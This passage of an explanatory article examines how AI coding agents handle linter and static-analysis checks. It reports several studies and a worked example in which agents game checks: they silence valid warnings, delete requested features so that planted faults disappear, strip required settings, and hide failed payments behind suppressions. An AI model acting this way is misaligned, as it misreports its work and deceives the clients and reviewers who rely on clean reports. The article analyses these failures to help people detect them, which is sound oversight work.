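The largest case comes from *Codified-guidance-is-insufficient*, an entry in an online catalogue of faults in AI-generated code. A project called pollypm had switched on Ruff's rule against catching every exception, but its code contained 1,066 comments silencing that rule. This is close to the 1,356 suppressed warnings about overly broad exception handlers that Hu and colleagues found across all 46 of their projects. The catalogue doesn't establish whether an agent or a developer added the comments.

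The forum thread *Latest version adds ignores on save* is even weaker evidence. In it, a user of the AI code editor Cursor reported that saving a file automatically added a comment to ignore any unused variable. Nobody in the thread identified the cause, which could have been an editor setting rather than a decision by a model.

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) reports how often agents suppressed errors when they had permission to do so. The agents added type information to two old JavaScript projects with 633 type errors. They were told to suppress an error only if they couldn't resolve it without changing how the program behaved, and to mark real bugs for a person to review. On average, they added 383 necessary suppressions and 26 avoidable ones. In some of the avoidable cases, an agent silenced a warning everywhere a faulty piece of code was used instead of dealing with it at its source. The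 agents were following instructions and suppressing errors from a type checker, so the figures don't measure how often agents silence a linter on their own initiative.

The closest comparison with people is in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026), which covers 545 TypeScript pull requests by agents and 269 by people, all of which changed type declarations. Agents added the type `any` nine times as often as people, an average of 2.16 times per pull request against 0.24. They also used more type assertions, which override the type the compiler has inferred for a value. Some of the gap could come from agents making larger changes or working on different tasks, and `any` is sometimes a reasonable choice. The agents also differed from each other, and GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it.

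Wynter's experiment provides a rate for deletion. Each of three Claude models worked on 25 faulty pull requests, five times under each set of conditions. This table shows in how many of the 125 runs the agent got rid of the planted faults by removing the new feature:

| Model | No checker | Checker | Checker that also reports deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
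| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

A checker that looks only for the fault would count all of these as successes. By that measure, Claude Fable 5.1 working without a checker dealt with the faults in 80% of its runs, but it repaired them and kept the feature in only 45%. Reporting deletions to the agent nearly eliminated the problem. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the faults were planted, so the rates may not match those in ordinary work. Still, confirming that everything the client asked for is present is a basic precaution that is easy to adopt with any checker.

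A 2026 study of real coding sessions found severe weakening of checks or review in 1.9% of one dataset. That figure also includes skipped tests and unapproved merges, so it doesn't show how often linter checks were weakened.

Researchers could measure lint suppression by counting new suppression comments in comparable commits by agents and by people. They would also need to read a sample of the comments, because an agent that suppresses twice as many warnings as a person may have received twice as many false positives.

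### Why working to the checker weakens it

Suppose a piece of work contains 100 breaches of a standard and the tool can see 40 of them. The supplier repairs those 40 and gets a clean report, with 60 breaches left. The table adds a careful supplier, and a careless one who hides ten of the breaches instead of repairing them:

| Supplier | Breaches at first | Warnings at first | Breaches repaired | Warnings at the end | Breaches left |
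|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Careless | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Careless, hides ten | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The final report is the same for all three suppliers, so a client who wants to use the checker to compare them should also ask for the results of the first run.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. It applies even to honest suppliers, such as the second supplier in the table, which repaired every breach the tool reported. Training a model on linter scores has the same effect before the model writes any code for the client.

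*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) found that giving models security warnings can produce more working programs with clean reports without producing more that are secure. Three models wrote Python programs for 73 tasks likely to trigger such warnings, both unaided and with warnings from Bandit or Semgrep passed to them by four different methods, which gave 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all 12. The share that worked and were actually secure rose significantly in only two and fell in seven of the other ten, partly because the models broke programs while trying to remove the warnings.

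With one method, for example, the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs that worked and had no warnings rose from 19% to 49%, but the share that worked and were secure fell from 35% to 30%. So at least 19% of all the programs worked and had no warnings but were insecure, which is more than a third of the working programs with a clean report.

A language model judged whether the programs were secure, which is difficult even for human experts. Two experts who labelled a sample of 50 programs agreed on only 33. With 73 tasks, the study could also have missed small improvements in security. But the share of clean reports rose by 12 to 48 percentage points, and the study would probably have detected security gains that large.

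On another set of tasks, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. A model that fixed every reported flaw would still have left more than 94% of those programs insecure.

### Gaming the check or mistaking it for the task

An agent can get a clean report on work that still breaches the standard, and this can happen for two different reasons. The agent may be gaming the check, meaning it has good reason to know the fault is still there and changes the work to get it past the checker. Or it may have mistaken the checker's list of warnings for the whole task.

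One of Wynter's pull requests shows the second kind of failure. It made one setting of a shared function mandatory but left four calls without it. The checker reported only one of the four. In four out of five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected that call and stopped. Without the checker, it dealt with all four calls in every run. The model could find the other calls, but it usually stopped looking when it had the checker's report. The two larger models gave the setting a default value, which fixed all the calls at once. Wynter's company has since changed the checker to report all four.

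Wynter's results give reason to be cautious about calling feature deletion gaming, even though it looks more like it. Claude Fable 5.1 deleted features most often when it had no checker to satisfy. It also deleted them in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests with no planted fault. It had been told to fix any problems that the pull request introduced, and removing the new code literally does that.

Agents can also give a checker more authority than it should have. In one group of tasks that Lunghi and colleagues used, a web server had to accept connections from outside its own machine, which a Semgrep rule warns against. The models were told to follow a warning only if it didn't conflict with the task, but in 79 of 83 cases they removed the required setting, and outside users could no longer reach the server. They had removed what the rule flags rather than hidden it, but at the expense of the task.

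The finished work often can't show which of these happened, since an agent might replace `pass` with a line of logging for either reason. The instructions and the record of the session are more useful:

| Evidence | Points to gaming | Points to mistaking the check for the task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | They included the clause and its purpose | They were only to clear the warnings |
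| The session record | The agent notes that the fault remains, or tries different wordings until the rule stops matching | The agent reads the warning, makes the suggested edit and stops |
| The final message | It describes a hidden fault as fixed | It accurately lists the edits and any suppressions |
| A second attempt, with the full clause and a note that the checker misses some breaches | The agent hides the fault again | The agent repairs the fault and looks for others |

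None of this evidence is conclusive by itself. An agent's written reasoning may leave out what led to a decision, and a false final message can come from misreading a confusing log. The second attempt is the best test because it changes the one thing an honest misunderstanding depends on. It should be repeated several times, since the same agent can behave differently on the same task.

If the agent repairs the fault once it has the full clause, better instructions will probably prevent most such cases. If it still hides the fault, a person should also check the rest of its work, including the parts where the checker gave no warning.

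## Approving exceptions and accepting the work

Sometimes breaking a rule is the better choice, because following it would make the code too slow or stop it from reaching the hardware it controls. For MISRA C, such a breach becomes a deviation once someone has justified it, recorded it and had it approved. MISRA's guide to claiming compliance includes an example from an invented car project. The software repeatedly multiplies two 16-bit numbers and stores the result in 32 bits:

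```c
prod = qty * time_step;
```

Rule 10.6 forbids this, because a reader can't easily tell whether the computer multiplies in 16 bits or 32. In 16 bits, 1,000 × 1,000 would come out as 16,960. To comply, a programmer can convert both numbers to 32 bits first. But the project's compiler then calls a library routine that takes up to 100 processor cycles instead of one. The software could miss a 10-microsecond deadline, and the car could exceed its legal emissions limit.

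The project's deviation record covers these points:

| What the record should contain | In the example |
|---|---|
| The guideline | Rule 10.6 |
| The circumstances in which a breach is acceptable | Multiplications in one kind of calculation |
| The reason | Speed |
| The background | How the compiler treats each version, and four alternatives the team rejected |
| Risks and precautions | None |
| Every place where the breach occurs | Ten tagged locations |

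The rejected alternatives included a new processor, which would have cost about $250,000. The software team leader raised the deviation, and the engineering director approved it four weeks later.

A careful approver should have sent the record back. It describes the two versions of the code as functionally identical, but C converts 16-bit numbers to `int`, a signed type, before multiplying them. On this compiler, an `int` can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. If both numbers are 50,000, the product is 2.5 billion, and the C language doesn't define the result. The program would often still get the right answer, but an optimising compiler may assume that overflow never happens. The record needs a precaution that keeps the two numbers small enough for their product to fit in an `int`.

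The example also contains a clerical error, since the comment beside the code refers to deviation R_00102 while the record's number is D_00102. A short program could catch that mistake by matching comments with records, but finding the overflow takes someone who knows C well. MISRA asks that the people who approve deviations be especially knowledgeable and experienced.

### Reasons that justify a deviation

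MISRA accepts four kinds of reason:

- The breach improves the overall quality of the code, for example its speed, without reducing safety or security.
- The program needs access to hardware that standard C can't provide.
- The breach appears only when the project combines its own code with code from elsewhere.
- The breach is inside code from elsewhere that was never meant to comply, and it doesn't compromise safety or security.

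A project may not deviate from a guideline just for the developer's convenience, or if a reasonable alternative way of writing the code would avoid the breach. Someone must also consider how the deviation would affect other guidelines, because the protection one guideline gives may depend on another. A designated technical authority must consent to the deviation.

An agent that suppresses a warning because several repairs failed is doing so for convenience. The last reason in the list, which covers code from elsewhere, is also a weak excuse for an agent's breaches, because the supplier can have the agent rewrite its code. MISRA's examples of code from elsewhere include automatically generated code, but that category is for tools that generate code from a model of the system. According to Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, MISRA doesn't extend the same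 leniency to code from language models, because they lack the deterministic guarantees of those tools.

### Agreeing on exceptions in advance

Most deviations arise in situations that have come up before. MISRA therefore lets projects use deviation permits, which describe a common situation and the conditions under which a breach is acceptable. A permit for the multiplication above applies only if the two numbers are 16-bit, the result is 32-bit, and the calculation contains no other operation. The project still needs a deviation record, but much of it can refer to the permit.

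MISRA publishes permits for MISRA C:2012, mainly for automatically generated code and low-level work such as hardware access. A project doesn't have to accept a breach just because a published permit covers it. Acquirers and suppliers can also write their own permits, as misra-c confirmed on MISRA's forum in *When will MISRA C:2012 permits be available?* (2020).

At the start of a project, the acquirer and supplier also agree on how strictly each guideline will apply. MISRA puts every guideline in one of three categories. Nobody may break a mandatory guideline. A project may break a required guideline only with a deviation. It should follow advisory guidelines as far as is reasonably practical, and it has to identify breaches but doesn't need deviations for them. The two parties record any changes to these categories in a guideline re-categorization plan:

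| MISRA's category | Categories the parties may change it to |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | None |
| Required | Mandatory |
| Advisory | Required, mandatory or disapplied |

"Disapplied" means the project ignores the guideline, and the plan must explain why. A supplier under pressure can't negotiate a required guideline down to advisory.

MISRA finds that projects have compelling reasons to deviate from only a few required guidelines, so a project can make many of the others mandatory. In Electronic Design's *The Human Side of MISRA C Compliance*, Graeme Wintle, whose consultancy helps companies comply with MISRA C, warns that making all the advisory guidelines mandatory too can lead to convoluted code that is no safer. For example, a total ban on `goto` rules out a legitimate way to handle errors and release resources.

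The parties also have to decide who approves new deviations. The supplier can approve its own and have the acquirer review them at milestones, but the acquirer may reject some after the supplier has built on them. Or the acquirer can make most guidelines mandatory and allow deviations only under agreed permits, which takes more preparation and can delay the work when a new situation arises. The stricter arrangement is usually better for work by agents, because an agent can produce many deviations between two milestones, each with a plausible explanation.

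### Rules for suppressions

Most software projects don't need a full deviation record for every suppression, but they can apply the same principles in four rules.

The first is that every suppression must name one rule and give a reason:

```python
except Exception:  # noqa: BLE001 - plugins can raise anything; caller gets the error
```

A small open-source tool described in thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* looks for suppression comments in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript, and prints a warning for any that has no justification beside it or at the top of the file. The warning includes an instruction to AI agents not to add a justification without a person's permission. But the tool can't detect who wrote the justification, and it accepts any reason of ten characters or more beside the code, so an agent could pass the check by writing "needed for now". The tool also skips the tests folder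 by default, which a team may want to change.

The second rule is that the checker must report suppressions that no longer hide anything. About half of the Pylint suppressions that Hu and colleagues studied hid nothing, and any of them could hide a new breach later. The plugin described in ESLint Community's *Getting Started* can report unused suppressions in JavaScript. The programming language Rust has a suppression called `expect`, which produces a warning if the code stops triggering the rule. *Prefer Expect For Lint Suppressions* suggests telling coding agents to use it for any suppression that should disappear once someone fixes the code.

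Third, nobody should be able to suppress certain rules on their own. *Suppressions of Suppressions* (Abramov, 2025) describes a linter rule at Facebook that warned programmers who tried to suppress certain other rules. Abramov considers suppressions generally useful, since rules are sometimes wrong and teams need a way to introduce new ones gradually. But breaking some rules can take down a whole site, and Abramov admits breaking things with suppressions that seemed safe. ESLint Community's *@eslint-community/eslint-comments/no-restricted-disable* documents a similar public rule.

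But a determined programmer can also suppress the rule against suppressions. Abramov recommends searching for these double suppressions and blocking the change until the team responsible for the site approves it. An agent told to clear every warning may well try the same trick, so the search should run on a server, as a separate script that no comment in the code can switch off.

The last rule is that someone other than the producer must approve each exception. GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal* describes how a company can require programmers to get approval from an organisation owner or security manager before they dismiss a security warning. This covers only warnings that people dismiss on the website, so suppression comments in the code need a separate review. A second agent can help by looking for weak reasons for exceptions, but it may accept the same bad reasons as the first if both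 run on the same model.

### How well an agent chooses between repair and suppression

*CodeCureAgent* provides some evidence on how far to trust an agent with these decisions. The researchers gave their agent 1,000 warnings from SonarQube, a static analyser, in 106 Java projects. The agent could read the relevant code and the rule's documentation before deciding how to handle each warning. A program accepted the resulting edit if the project still built, the warning was gone, no new warnings had appeared and the project's tests passed.

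One of the researchers then inspected 291 of the decisions, one for each SonarQube rule in the sample:

| The agent's decision | Inspected | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 191 | 186 (97%) | 5 |
| Suppress the warning | 100 | 81 (81%) | 19 |
| Total | 291 | 267 (92%) | 24 |

Although overall accuracy was 92%, the more important result is that 19 of the 100 suppressions silenced a valid warning. The automatic checks did not prevent this. They accepted 303 of the agent's 304 suppressions, because any suppression, justified or not, removes the warning and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

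The agent also had more freedom than the researchers' term for these cases, "false positive", suggests. Its instructions were to consider whether the developer might have broken the rule on purpose and whether a repair would break the program. Either may be grounds for a deviation, but that doesn't make the warning false. In one case, SonarQube warned that a function passed two values in reverse order. The agent looked up where the project used the function and correctly concluded that the reversal was deliberate. In other cases, a developer may have broken a rule on purpose for a reason that MISRA would reject.

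The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Of the 24 wrong decisions, 11 contradicted evidence the model had already collected. In another 11, the rule's documentation was poor or the agent had read too little of the code. A better model may not help much when the documentation doesn't explain what the rule is for. The inspected sample gives rare rules as much weight as common ones, so the error rate in everyday use could be higher or lower.

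These results support letting an agent propose suppressions for a person to approve. The person would have had to read 304 proposals instead of 1,000 warnings. The agent's repairs also need some review. For example, one warning concerned archive files that expand to an enormous size when unpacked. The agent limited how far a file could expand, but two tests failed, so it raised the limit until they passed. The new limit may be fine, but someone should check that it still stops a dangerous file.

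### What should come with a clean report

When the work is finished, the supplier has to give the acquirer enough evidence to check a clean report. MISRA's list of deliverables includes the enforcement plan, a compliance summary, any permits and the deviation records. The acquirer can also ask for proof of which checks the supplier ran and which breaches they found. For work by an agent, a useful package would look like this:

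| Evidence | What the acquirer can find out |
|---|---|
| The tool's version, settings and options | Whether a second run gives the same result |
| The tool's log | Whether it read every file without errors |
| Results on planted breaches | Whether each rule works with these settings |
| A summary for every guideline | Which guidelines the work meets, breaks or was never checked against |
| All exceptions, with reasons and approvals | Which breaches remain, and who accepted them |
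| Results of manual review | What people examined, and what they found |

For each guideline, MISRA's summary must give the lowest level of compliance in any part of the project. If a team checks its own code against an advisory guideline but ignores that guideline in a library it uses, the summary must list the guideline as disapplied for the whole project.

MISRA suggests testing an analyser on a set of small files that each break one guideline. The tool should find the breach in every file. MISRA's suite of examples for MISRA C:2004 and MISRA C:2012 may help, but MISRA had not updated it for the 2023 and 2025 editions, according to the MISRA C Working Group in the forum thread *Compiler*. MISRA acknowledges that such tests show only a basic level of performance, but they can still expose important gaps. For example, Bandit with its default settings does not report a lone `pass` after `except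 ZeroDivisionError`.

The acquirer can strengthen this test by planting breaches in a copy of the delivered work, with at least one in each main folder. These breaches show whether a rule works, as small separate files would, but also reveal excluded folders and local settings that switch rules off. The supplier shouldn't know in advance where the breaches will be. For a building model, the acquirer could narrow a few doors on different floors and change one door into a generic object.

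The acquirer should then run the checker on the original delivery with its own copy of the agreed settings, because the agent may have changed the settings file in the delivery. It should run the checker a second time with suppression comments ignored, which many linters allow. The second run shows every warning the comments were hiding, and the acquirer can check each one against the approved exceptions.

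### Checking one delivery

Suppose an agent has updated the order system of an online shop, and the delivery contains 1,200 functions. The acquirer's run confirms that there are no open warnings. The run with suppressions ignored reveals 14 warnings that were not in the previous version, each behind a new suppression. A reviewer reads the code around all 14:

| What the reviewer finds | Number | Decision |
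|---|---|---|
| The tool is wrong and the code follows the rule | 6 | Accept, with a note explaining why |
| The code breaks a naming rule to match an outside library | 3 | Accept as deviations |
| An exception handler hides a failed payment | 2 | Send back |
| The only reason given is that a repair would take too long | 2 | Send back |
| The comment silences every rule and gives no reason | 1 | Send back |

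The reviewer accepts nine suppressions and sends back five. At least four of the five hide real breaches that nobody had agreed to accept, including two that could cost the shop money, so the clean report was misleading. Because more than a third of the new suppressions were rejected, the acquirer should also review the same agent's older ones. The supplier should search for similar faults elsewhere, because the agent hid two failed payments behind suppressions and may have hidden another by rewriting the code.

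After the supplier repairs the five, the acquirer runs the checks again. The report is clean, and only the nine accepted suppressions are new. The acquirer then picks 60 of the 1,200 functions at random. A reviewer checks each one by hand against the whole standard, including the clauses no tool can check, and finds no breaches.

### What 60 clean functions show

The sample can't show that the other 1,140 functions are free of breaches, but it does limit how many are likely to be faulty. If a share `p` of all the functions contains a breach, each randomly chosen function has a chance of `1 − p` of being sound. The chance that all 60 are sound is therefore about:

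```
(1 − p)^60
```

| Share of functions with a breach | Chance that all 60 in the sample are sound |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

If 10% of the functions were faulty, a clean sample would be almost impossible. If 1% were faulty, it would be more likely than not. To get a 95% upper bound, the acquirer finds the share at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

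```
(1 − p)^60 = 0.05
         p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60)
           = 0.049, or 4.9%
```

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives `60 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05)`, and `ln(0.05)` is about −3. For small values of `p`, `ln(1 − p)` is close to `−p`, so `p` is about 3/60, or 5%. If a random sample of `n` units contains no breaches, the upper bound is about `3/n`.

The acquirer can conclude that fewer than about 5% of the functions contain a breach. The method used to calculate this upper limit sets it below the true share at most 5% of the time. The probability that the true share is below 5% also depends on how good the supplier's work usually is, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

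A bound of 4.9% still allows for 58 faulty functions out of 1,200. It also depends on several assumptions:

- **The acquirer chose the functions at random, after the supplier had finished.** If the supplier chooses them, or knows which ones the reviewer will read, the bound means nothing. Reading ten functions in each of six files would be quicker, but functions in the same file often share the same faults, so the sample would be worth less than 60 separate choices.
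- **The reviewer notices every breach.** If the reviewer would notice only 70% of the faulty functions, the bound rises to 4.9% / 0.7, or 7%. The acquirer can estimate this share by planting a few known breaches among the functions the reviewer reads.
- **A breach belongs to a function.** Reading functions one at a time won't reveal a missing feature, or two parts of the system that work separately but not together.
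- **The acquirer takes only one sample.** If 5% of the functions are faulty, a clean sample has a 4.6% chance of occurring on the first attempt, but a 38% chance of occurring at least once in ten attempts.

The last assumption matters particularly with agents, which can easily resubmit work many times. If a sample contains a breach, the supplier should fix that function, find out why the breach happened, and look for others like it throughout the delivery. The acquirer should then draw a larger sample, not just another 60, and limit the number of attempts before someone reviews the whole delivery.

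Sampling is also a poor way to find rare faults. To bring the bound down to 1%, a reviewer would have to read about 300 functions without finding a breach. If only one of the 1,200 functions were faulty, a random sample would need 1,140 functions to have a 95% chance of including it. Where a single breach could do serious harm, such as in payment code, the acquirer should have every function reviewed and use sampling only for the rest of the code.

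### Matching the effort to the risk

At 15 minutes for each of the 14 suppressions and ten minutes for each of the 60 functions, reviewing the delivery takes 13.5 hours, possibly much longer than the agent took to write the code. At £60 an hour, the review costs £810. If a serious fault would cost the shop £50,000, the review has to lower the chance of one by about 1.6 percentage points to pay for itself. It would be a waste of money for a script that someone will run once and delete.

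Wintle estimates that following MISRA C from the start of a project adds 10% to 15% to development time, while making existing code comply can add 30% to 35%. The estimates come from one consultant's projects at a company that sells this kind of work, but MISRA also advises against leaving compliance until the end, because late changes can introduce new faults. MISRA accepts that rewriting code with a good record to make it comply may do more harm than good.

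Approval can also become a bottleneck. GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for code scanning* warns that its approval process can cause friction and advises companies to make sure they have enough reviewers first. Reviewers with a long queue may start approving requests without reading the code, which gives the acquirer a signature but no real check. Permits help by reducing the number of new decisions. Relaxing the procedure for low-risk rules helps too:

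| Type of work | Exceptions | Review by hand |
|---|---|---|
| One-off script | The agent may suppress style rules if it lists them | Check the script's output |
| Ordinary internal software | A person approves each new suppression, with permits for common cases | Random sample |
| Software that handles payments or controls a vehicle | Most guidelines are mandatory, and a technical authority approves every deviation | All critical code, and a random sample of the rest |

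Completing the procedure doesn't release either party from its legal duties. MISRA's guide warns that complying with it, or with any other standard, "does not of itself confer immunity from legal obligations". If the shop's new order system exposed customers' addresses, the clean report and the nine approved exceptions might help show how much care the shop and its supplier had taken, but they wouldn't settle whether that care was enough.
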